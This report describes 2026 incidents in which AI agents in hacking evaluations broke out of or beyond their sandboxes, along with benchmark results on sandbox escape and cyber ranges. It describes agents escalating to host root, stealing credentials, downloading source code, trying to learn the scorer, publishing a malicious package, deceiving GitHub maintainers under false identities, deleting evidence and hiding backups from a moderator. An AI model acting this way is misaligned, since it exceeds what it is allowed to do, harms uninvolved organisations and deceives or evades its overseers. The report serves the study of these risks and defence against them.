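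What this let an agent do depended on the identity's permissions. The GPT-5.6 agent that had reproduced the exploit could read details of its own machine and container, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Other agents found identities with broader permissions. According to Hatagale, a storage component could create containers throughout the cluster, and no rule rejected containers with dangerous rights. By 19:53, in the timeline that noze summarises, the agent had created a container with access to the host machine's disk and gained root on the machine. OpenAI describes this step slightly differently, saying the agent entered a privileged program and then the host. Either way, the agent escalated its privileges through an overly broad permission, which closely fits MITRE's Escape to Host technique.

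Agents then spread containers across eleven machines and set them up to come back after deletion (persistence). In its summary, OpenAI confirms root access only on "at least one" production machine. The counts of 41 workers and eleven machines are consistent because one machine can run several workers.

Most of the credentials came from inside the cluster. Between about 18:00 and 21:00, agents collected keys to Hugging Face's cloud accounts, a private key for its source code service, a key for its VPN (the private network that connects company devices to internal systems) and a working token for its internal messaging. The next day they extracted more from workers in four cloud regions, including database credentials and dozens of keys for other companies' services. They also took a key that signs identity tokens, and did the same in OpenAI's repository on July 13.

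The accounts seem to differ widely on how many credentials the agents found, mainly because they count different things. OpenAI's figure of 14 covers only the users' credentials found on July 10, a discovery that Wijk and colleagues mention without a number. Hugging Face's first disclosure refers to "several credentials used by our services", and Hatagale reports that one stored secret held 136 keys. None of these is a total, and the 14 users' credentials were the least powerful.

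### Into other clusters

Late on July 11, the agents used a stolen credential for the system that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. The company had given one connector the same credential on several clusters and had mistakenly granted it administrator rights, so anyone holding the credential could administer all of them (lateral movement). The weakness was again an overly broad permission, and this step required no software flaw.

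noze puts the first use at 22:43. OpenAI has an agent reading the credential shortly before midnight, then listing about 54 destinations and obtaining "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access". The phrase is odd, since an administrator can normally do more than read. It may describe what that agent did, not what the credential allowed. In any case, early on July 12 other agents created containers in two further clusters. One of these containers had access to the disk, network and running processes of its host, although that cluster was itself a sandbox.

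OpenAI reports that the agents took under 13 hours to get from one worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters. Thirteen hours from the first command at 16:07 would end at about 05:00 on July 12, so the figure apparently includes the containers in the other clusters. According to Hugging Face's timeline, the agents first had administrator access to several clusters after just over six and a half hours.

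noze concludes that the intrusion turned on identities more than on code. This seems right for everything after the foothold. The two dataset flaws got the agents in, but after that they relied largely on credentials that a worker should not have been able to read and on rights that nobody had meant to grant. A human intruder with the same foothold could have taken the same route, as Hugging Face itself acknowledges.

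### The private network and the source code

Hugging Face restricted its source code repositories by network as well as by password, so a stolen key alone could not open them. The VPN key let the agents pass the network check. noze reports that a compromised production machine joined the VPN at 21:23 on July 11, and OpenAI records the agents' base at Modal joining at 22:59 on July 12. These are probably separate events. The second is more striking because the base had started with no path to Hugging Face's internal network.

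Both digests of Hugging Face's report include the number 181, but noze takes it as the number of enrolled devices the agents could reach, and Hatagale as the number of times agents enrolled in the VPN. Hatagale's reading fits what else is known, because the agents worked from short-lived sandboxes and would have had to enrol again each time one disappeared. If noze's reading is correct, the agents could reach far more of the company's equipment.

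By 00:50 on July 13, less than two hours after the base joined the VPN, agents had downloaded Hugging Face's source code. OpenAI says they downloaded four private repositories in total. Agents had also got into the company's internal messaging service, Slack, and Swarm traces found that they searched it for information about their evaluation (collection).

On July 13 an agent also modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the main code. This triggered an automated build that contacted an outside address, which showed that the agents could run code in the build system too. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached a release or a production system. If someone had merged it, the agents might have been able to affect software that Hugging Face distributes, which ATT&CK calls a supply chain compromise.

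According to noze's digest, Hugging Face said that the agents had write access but that a review found "no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes". Taken literally, this conflicts with OpenAI's account of a draft pull request, which requires a branch with a changed file. The review probably looked at what remained after the branch was deleted. The two accounts agree on the outcome, and Hugging Face also checked its published packages and container images and found them unaltered.

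### What the agents took and what they left alone

Hugging Face reports that the agents read customer content in only five datasets, but its descriptions of those datasets differ. In the passage skybrian quotes, the datasets held solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges. In the passage Schneier quotes, their names and files only "suggest a connection" to such challenges and solutions. Only the first description establishes that the agents obtained any answers.

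OpenAI's report partly describes how the agents took data out (exfiltration). One agent downloaded a private 16-megabyte CyberGym archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face. Another used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file to the base at Modal. A few hours later, an agent brought the same file into OpenAI's test environment through the package repository. GPT-5.6 agents also read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models and copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one. It is unclear whether both of these datasets are among Hugging Face's five.

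Hatagale counts 56 actions that took data out, about 0.3% of the total. The agents read an internal database but did not write to it, and Hugging Face's network records rule out bulk extraction from it. The only customer records the agents read were operational ones about searches on the dataset server. The company found no changes to its users' public models, datasets or applications.

The agents stored much of what they took in public repositories, links and datasets, whereas a human thief usually keeps stolen files to himself, at least until he can sell or use them. HiddenLayer retrieved stolen files with their contents largely intact. The links that Swarm traces found contained Hugging Face keys and stayed online for more than two months. Hugging Face had revoked the keys in July, which limited the harm, but anyone who decoded the links could still see details of its internal systems.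 The researchers also found that agents had ignored clear signs from Hugging Face that the data was sensitive, and had tried to delete evidence of their work.

The agents did little that counts as impact under ATT&CK. They made every destructive request to the cloud service in a test mode, which carries nothing out. Hatagale calls this "deliberate restraint", which is generous, because a test mode is also a convenient way to find out what an identity is allowed to do. Hatagale adds that the cloud's permission rules denied every real change, which implies that agents attempted some. The agents had no evident reason to destroy anything, but permissions seem to have protected Hugging Face's cloud accounts at least as much as restraint did.

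### Whether they got what they came for

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI largely agreed in its report. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that a flag obtained by cheating would pass as legitimate. The agents hoped to learn this from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. Proper solutions would have been of limited use to them, because many already believed that their tasks were impossible, and they had also worked out how to produce the flags.

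The transcripts are better evidence of motive than the victim's logs, which record only what the agents opened and copied. A victim that sees an intruder copying test solutions will naturally assume the solutions were the goal.

OpenAI states that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. This is doubtful if the objective was to understand the scorer. Wijk and colleagues report that activity against Hugging Face fell sharply by the morning of July 12, partly because the agents had found little that helped them trick the scorer. Many runs had also ended by then, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. The remaining agents joined the VPN from Modal and downloaded the source code that night.

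## What happened when the sandbox was open by mistake?

OpenAI's agents had to exploit software flaws before they could reach the internet freely. In several other cases from 2026, agents had a working connection from the start or found one that nobody had closed. These agents then attacked real companies and people, mostly with basic methods.

The best documented of these cases involve Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online ended in unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. By the time the report was published on July 30, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three, and neither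 had noticed an intruder.

The search had missed some runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident, from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic describes all four incidents and retracts part of the July account in a later assessment of its models' behaviour, last corrected on September 10.

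### An open connection in four exercises

Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, built all four exercises. Each was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent gets a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to retrieve a secret string (the flag). The prompts described Claude as having no internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Neither company noticed the open connection until July, and Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

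In one exercise, the agent's container was connected directly to the internet. In another, the agent found credentials that turned out to give access to the real internet. In the remaining two, the agent could get out through other machines in the exercise. Some agents therefore had to look for a way out, but nothing was in place to stop them once they found it.

### A real company with a fictional company's name

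Irregular had given one fictional target a name that matched a real domain. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company (reconnaissance) and found the real company's web application.

The agent got in through vulnerabilities in the company's systems (initial access), took application and infrastructure credentials (credential access) and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It attacked the same company in four runs of the exercise. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories (collection) and deleted a user's account (impact). Anthropic left the deletion out of its July report, although it already called the incident the most serious of the three. The agent lost access when the company's server stopped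 responding.

In all four runs, the agent recognised at some point in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. It assumed the company must be part of the exercise because the names matched and the site was reachable.

Anthropic later interrupted copies of one run to ask the model whether it was authorised to enter the system. The answer was yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always admitted that it did not have permission.

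### A malicious package on a public registry

Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers. The instructions included installing a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. If the agent registered the missing name, it could put its own code on the machine of anyone who followed the instructions.

To do this it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. The email providers it tried required a phone number, so the agent tried to buy one, looking for cryptocurrency and trying to use credentials for payment services. These attempts failed, but more than a thousand actions after it started, it found a disposable email service that PyPI accepted (resource development). It then published three versions of a malicious package.

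Fifteen real systems installed the package and ran its code (execution). Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolated environments to check them, which would make the installs less serious than they sound. But one firm's scanner exposed its credentials to the package, and the agent used them to enter the firm's live database (credential access, then lateral movement). PyPI removed the package within an hour. The agent was preparing another package when its session timed out.

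Early in the run, the agent reasoned that if this was the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026 and partly because it did not recognise the issuers of the sites' security certificates. When the scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

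In July, Anthropic accepted that the model had believed this. It has since said that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the agent had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs but seldom did so during the task.

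Anthropic also searched the model's internal activity for unspoken doubts. It found faint signs of them but considers these inconclusive, because the tool that translates the activity into words can produce made-up explanations.

### A scan of 9,000 systems

The third incident involved an unreleased research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the agent was still working on it. The agent went looking for the machine, got online, and ran a long series of tests to check whether the internet it had reached was real. It concluded that this internet was a sealed replica.

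The agent scanned roughly 9,000 targets (reconnaissance) and mistook the machines near its own target for those of other contestants. It broke into one company's application by reading credentials on an exposed debugging page and by SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor's input runs as a database command (initial access). It downloaded files (collection) and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely (command and control). Anthropic first wrote in its assessment that the agent had penetrated several neighbouring systems, then corrected the number to one.

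Later the agent noticed a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and ended the attack unprompted. In July, Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might respond better, since only the newest of the three had stopped. Its later tests weaken that suggestion. When researchers replayed the run from the moment the agent recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in many of the others, but the replays were too short to tell.

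### An agent that tried to quit

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible. The agent recognised this and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The agent tried to end the task seven more times.

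Between these attempts it kept looking for the flag. It got online and found an outside party's machine that it could access. A password in a file there gave it administrator rights (credential access and privilege escalation). It gathered more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter (persistence) and read one person's personal information (collection). It stopped when it reached its text limit.

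This agent never described its surroundings as a simulation. It treated the outside machines as part of the exercise and almost never considered that they might belong to someone else. Anthropic finds this case less worrying than the others because the agent tried to stop, but the intrusion probably went further than it would have if the exit command had worked.

### What made the models stop

Anthropic tested the agents in the first three incidents by restarting each from a chosen point in its record, often after changing a few lines. The table gives some of the results, but the percentages are comparable only within a model because each model's tests were different.

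| Model | What Anthropic changed | Replays in which the model held back or stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | About 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | About 33% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the site that access was not permitted | About 77% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's message prohibiting access | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the task's limits just before the next action | 90% |
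| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | 40% |
| Research model | Nothing | 5.5% |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | 0% |
| Research model | Began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real | 100% |

More evidence that the target was real did little to restrain either model. Opus 4.7 had already identified the target as real, and Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but continued much as before. Telling Mythos 5 outright that the server was on the public internet did stop it from uploading its package there, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated registry instead.

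When its instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, the research model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. That fits the January case, in which the agent was inclined to give up but could not.

Anthropic now identifies two faults in its models. Their reasoning was biased, in that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were reckless, in that they pursued the task even when this could cause harm. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures, and people still disagree about whether they were. Anthropic found no sign that the agents coordinated with others, had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

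A training decision probably made Mythos 5 worse. Anthropic trained one version on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish them, and another without those tasks. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks leaving those tasks out was a mistake.

In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to apply to real systems because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and some models correctly said that the environment was fake.

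### Other companies' models at Irregular

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that one of its models had also attacked a real website during an Irregular test. The circumstances closely match those of the Opus 4.7 incident. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the connection was open, and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The model appears to have used a basic flaw to get in, and it also found and used credentials for operating the site.

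Meta confirmed a similar case the next day. According to its statement, reported by Reuters in The News, a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model Muse Spark internet access. Muse Spark exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Meta's statement does not establish what the model did after that, so it is evidence of initial access but not of any later stage.

In September Google confirmed three more intrusions, all from May. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Willison (2026), Google's Gemini model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two (credential access). Google says the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the target was a real company. It gave this as one reason for not disclosing the cases in July. Such restraint may not be reliable, because the replays of Anthropic's research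 model showed that a model that stops once may carry on in most repetitions.

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the name collision happened because Irregular, which normally checks that an invented company name is free, missed this little-known domain. The exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a production database. The instructions gave the model internal addresses for the simulated target, and in most runs the models stayed there. Irregular adds that the real site lacked common protections, so most leading models could exploit it easily.

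Irregular attributes all the later disclosures to the same underlying issue, arising from a single scenario. That may be true of the name collision, but Anthropic's three July incidents each came from a different scenario. Irregular also says it waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, yet Google's cases came out about a month after Irregular's August post.

The firm says this happens in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's figure is six out of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Both rates include runs in which the agent simply solved the exercise. The risk was probably much higher when the agent couldn't reach or break into the intended target, as in all but one of Anthropic's incidents.

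### False identities in a British government test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of the virtual machines. The mistake was leaving the rest of the internet open to the agents.

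AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models between July 25 and 28. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people, organisations or services. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 had 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, so the number of runs doesn't explain the gap.

Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It searched the code-sharing platform GitHub for words from its scenario (reconnaissance) and mistook an unrelated public project for part of the exercise. It then created accounts under false identities (resource development) and submitted malicious code to the project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes the code as looking like an ordinary bug fix. If the project had accepted it, the agent would have had a way into its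 users' systems (initial access).

The agent used a second false identity to pose as an independent reviewer and endorse the change. It emailed the project's maintainers under invented names and left hidden instructions for other people's coding agents. When another user publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. It then replaced the malicious part with a new variant while claiming to have corrected an accident (stealth). A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) reproduces, shows that the agent timed its second identity's defence to look independent.

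Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the code ran once, when a GitHub user who was suspicious of it tested it in an isolated container. The agent briefly had full control there. It looked around (discovery), tried to secure lasting access (persistence) and watched for GitHub credentials (credential access), but obtained none. AISI found no evidence that it got beyond the container. A human maintainer refused the contribution, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

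The concealment clearly distinguishes this incident from Anthropic's, one of which involved the same model. At PyPI, automated systems removed the package and nobody argued with the agent, whereas on GitHub the agent needed a person's approval and people were objecting. That may be why it turned to deception, although the two exercises also differed in other ways.

Agents in separate runs also used each other's work. One left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public (credential access). It also tried to make a server in its own sandbox reachable from the internet (resource development), but failed. The agents communicated through GitHub and had no private channel like the message board in OpenAI's package repository.

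AISI found that faulty task instructions in some runs led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed for the intended solution.

The AISI case also casts doubt on one of Anthropic's proposed remedies. Anthropic thought Claude would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. AISI's prompt named the networks that agents could attack, as OpenAI reports, and listed several systems as off limits. Its rules were incomplete because they did not explain how agents could use the internet. Still, the most serious run lasted more than 34 hours, and in Anthropic's replays a reminder of the limits lost much of its effect on the same model after three turns.

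### A wiki used as a message board

Another group of OpenAI's agents had permission to browse the web for research tasks. In May and June they turned DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, into a place to exchange answers. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the findings of four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. The agents' tasks seem to have had a time limit, and shared answers helped them finish.

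Agents made the first test edits on another wiki on May 11. They began posting to DSEWiki on May 24, and a human moderator removed their material on June 2. Two weeks later, the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. On June 19, they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. This resembles persistence, except that the agents were preserving information and had no secret access to preserve. According to TechSpot, the researchers' published data contains 14,666 edits under 3,103 agent names and ends on July 2.

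Anyone could edit the wiki, so nobody had to break into it. Willison infers that OpenAI's network controls were supposed to let agents read most websites without changing them. The wiki's old software did not properly separate reading from writing, so agents could post through a connection meant for reading. At least one agent also shared a way around the restriction on sending data to other sites. The sandbox was therefore open to writing by mistake, but agents also actively worked around its limits in places.

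Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers believe these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by September 10. They could not link the activity on most of the new sites to any company, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the activity on the German wiki. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, confirmed that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts.

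### Stages that drop out, and the word "escape"

When the sandbox was open, agents could skip the stages in which OpenAI's agents had attacked their own operator. None had to exploit a repository, gain root on the machine hosting its sandbox or create administrator accounts in the operator's network. Discovery inside the sandbox was shorter, though some agents still had to find the open route. Agents could therefore begin an attack with much less skill, because they no longer needed a flaw in a service that the operator had tried to secure.

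The agents still had to go through the stages directed at the victim, since they had no foothold in anyone else's network. Ordinary defences at the edge of a network could therefore still stop or delay them. Account checks at PyPI delayed Mythos 5 for most of its run, and a careful maintainer stopped it on GitHub. The website that shared its name with Irregular's fictional company had few such defences, and several models got into real systems during Irregular's tests with little difficulty.

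Whether these cases count as escapes depends on what the operator intended. The intrusions from Irregular's tests count in the broad sense, because agents reached networks the sandbox was supposed to block. AISI's case does not, because AISI had allowed the connection. In the wiki case, agents were allowed to visit the site but apparently not to post on it, so only the posting would count.

"Escape" also usually suggests that someone broke out, which is why Irregular objects to the word. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports a statement in which the firm denied that there had been a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". This is fair as a description of how the agents got online, and "unintended internet access" would be more exact. But it doesn't cover the systems they broke into once they were online, whose owners had no part in the test.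 It made no difference to those owners whether the sandbox had been broken or left open.

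## What do controlled tests show about each stage?

The real incidents of 2026 are a poor guide to how often an agent would succeed at a given stage. Researchers can measure this in a controlled test because they choose where the agent starts and which weaknesses to leave in place, and they repeat the attempt. In most of these tests, they tell the agent to attack, so the results show its ability but little about what it would do unprompted. The tests also tend to start partway through an intrusion.

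### Out of the container

SandboxEscapeBench, which researchers at the University of Oxford and AISI released in March 2026, tests the move from a container to its host (privilege escalation). It has 18 scenarios, each with a deliberate weakness that security researchers had already documented. The agent starts with a command line inside the container, usually with full rights there, so the test leaves out initial access. The agent is told to get out but not what the weakness is. To succeed, it must read a flag stored on the virtual machine that hosts the container.

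Marchand and colleagues graded the scenarios from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need to complete them. In the original round, each model made five attempts at each scenario. The table gives results for two of the strongest models in that round, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

| Difficulty | Scenarios | Kind of weakness | Time for a professional | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
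| 1 and 2 | 6 | Overly broad permissions or an exposed control interface | Up to 30 minutes | High |
| 3 | 7 | Known software flaws in five, overly broad permissions in two | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% for each model |
| 4 and 5 | 5 | Known flaws in the kernel or container-management software | 30 minutes to 2 hours | None |

In the six easiest scenarios, the container has more rights than it needs or can reach something that controls the host, so the agent can escape without exploiting a software flaw. The published averages imply that Opus 4.5 almost never failed on these. The researchers expect these setup mistakes to be the most common in practice, especially in developers' own tools and hastily built test systems.

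Many attempts cost about a dollar, so an agent that fails can try again cheaply, provided nobody notices the failure. Success rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

Some of the differences between models may reflect willingness more than skill. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its attempts, while the older GPT-5 succeeded in 50%. The researchers suspect that a change in training caused the drop. GPT-5.2 also used refusal language partway through about 46% of its attempts. In 92% of its failures, it stopped before its budget ran out, while Opus 4.5 never stopped early.

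The researchers also tried telling the agents which weakness to look for. With small budgets, this helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 considerably, which suggests that discovery takes up much of the early effort. With larger budgets, the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5.

While building the benchmark, the researchers found that models had escaped in four ways the researchers had not planned. Two used default login details left on the virtual machine (credential access), and two used a different kernel flaw from the intended one. The researchers closed these routes, but an agent in a real sandbox could also use a different stage from the one its operator has prepared for.

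Within two months the benchmark was close to obsolete, because Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, solved every scenario at least once. It had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget, so part of the improvement may come from longer runs. If it made five attempts at each scenario, as in the first round, and failed 14 times, it succeeded in about 84% of its attempts. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in about 66%.

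In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox had stopped responding. The researchers attribute such crashes to the agents' own exploits. They count a crash as a failure, which seems fair because a crash outside a test would cut off the agent and probably alert the operator. An accidental outage ended the first takeover of OpenAI's package repository in much the same way.

The benchmark cannot measure how often an agent would escape from a well-configured sandbox, because every scenario contains a way out and nobody is watching for intruders. It is also of limited use for choosing a sandbox. Rashidi found that researchers have almost never compared different isolation designs on the same test.

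### Across a simulated network

Researchers test longer chains of stages on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four subnetworks, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its 32 steps, which fall into nine milestones. These include reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft and lateral movement, and end with stealing data from a protected database.

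The agent starts with access to the network, and the range contains planted vulnerabilities. AISI's other main range in early 2026, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on a network that runs industrial equipment. A later range, Zero Energy, is a company network with much stronger security. The table lists AISI's main published results.

| Published in 2026 | Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
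| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 steps on average, finished in 3 of 10 runs |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Finished in 3 of 10 runs |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Finished in 6 of 10 runs |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Finished in 3 of 10 runs |
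| July | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Stalled after step 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed in every run |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

In April, no model could finish Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was no evidence that it could not attack industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model got through a month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

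GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that such a stall is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the skill for a particular step or may be unable to sustain a long plan.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of ranges from a different group, offers some support for the second explanation. In its tests, reported in June, agents could exploit real flaws in web applications and advance through internal networks, but struggled with long chains of steps once inside. Results varied widely from one run to the next. An average such as 22 of 32 steps can therefore hide a mix of complete successes and early failures, as it did for Mythos Preview, which finished three runs.

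The early ranges had no defenders, and the agents were not penalised for setting off alarms. Such tests probably overstate how often an agent would finish the chain in a monitored network, because agents seem weakest at stealth. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and 51%. The agents in *AgentCyberRange* also left warning signs when defences were active.

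AISI has also tested several models on a staging copy of its own systems, which had the same detection tools as the live version. Every model found weaknesses worth fixing. This test provides better evidence about real software than a range with planted flaws does, but finding weaknesses is only part of an intrusion.

### A network with no planted way in

Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's ranges when AISI published the results on December 1, took five months to build. It simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated computer for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that, unlike The Last Ones, the range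 contains no deliberate route for an attacker.

The agents started on a machine connected to the network but had no account on the company's systems. They had to recover the stored password data of the research network's main administrator account (credential access), which would give them control of that network's Windows computers. Two models succeeded, and the newer one was much faster and cheaper.

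| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

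The successful agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, where an agent could make substantial progress by recognising known weaknesses. In this test, an agent first had to work out where a weakness might be.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Nobody responded to alerts, and one Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked the latest security updates. The network also had no cloud services or real users, so it differed from most companies' networks in ways that could make an attack easier or harder.

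A misconfigured router in the range also let the agents reach protected internal services directly, so they could skip the foothold and the first lateral movement. AISI had intended them to take over machines nearer the edge first. It had resumed most of its testing only weeks before, after a pause prompted by its own incident in July. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had meanwhile tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests. The router error did not let agents out of the range, but it shows how easily a test can give agents more access than its designers planned.

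AISI's result is hard to reconcile with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", and the misconfigured router helped the agents in AISI's test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on Irregular's simulated network attacks but had no success on Zero Energy, so a high score on tests of separate skills evidently does not guarantee that an agent can break into a better-protected network.

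Only OpenAI's models have performed this well so far in AISI's published tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three new ranges with stronger security than the early ones. Kimi, an open-weight Chinese model from October, did about as well on these ranges as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, but neither completed AISI's hardest range.

### Agents and professionals on the same network

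The best direct comparison with people took place on a live network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a large research university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. Each participant received an account with a student's permissions, so this test also gave agents some of the access an outside intruder would have to obtain.

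The researchers asked each professional to work for at least ten hours. They scored each valid finding by its technical difficulty and seriousness, and gave more credit for exploiting a weakness than for only confirming it. They entered their own system, ARTEMIS, which directs several agents at once, in two versions that used different models.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
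|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, with several companies' models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, and the other version beat five. ARTEMIS was good at searching systematically and could pursue several leads at once, with up to eight agents active. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But ARTEMIS submitted more false findings than most of the professionals and had trouble with programs that require a graphical interface.

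The other agents stopped much earlier. One never got past early reconnaissance, and two refused the task. The rest mostly scanned the network (discovery) and reported the results, sometimes after one further check, such as whether a service allowed anonymous access. Codex reported that it had finished in under 20 minutes. By contrast, every professional found at least one critical weakness that gave system-level or administrator access.

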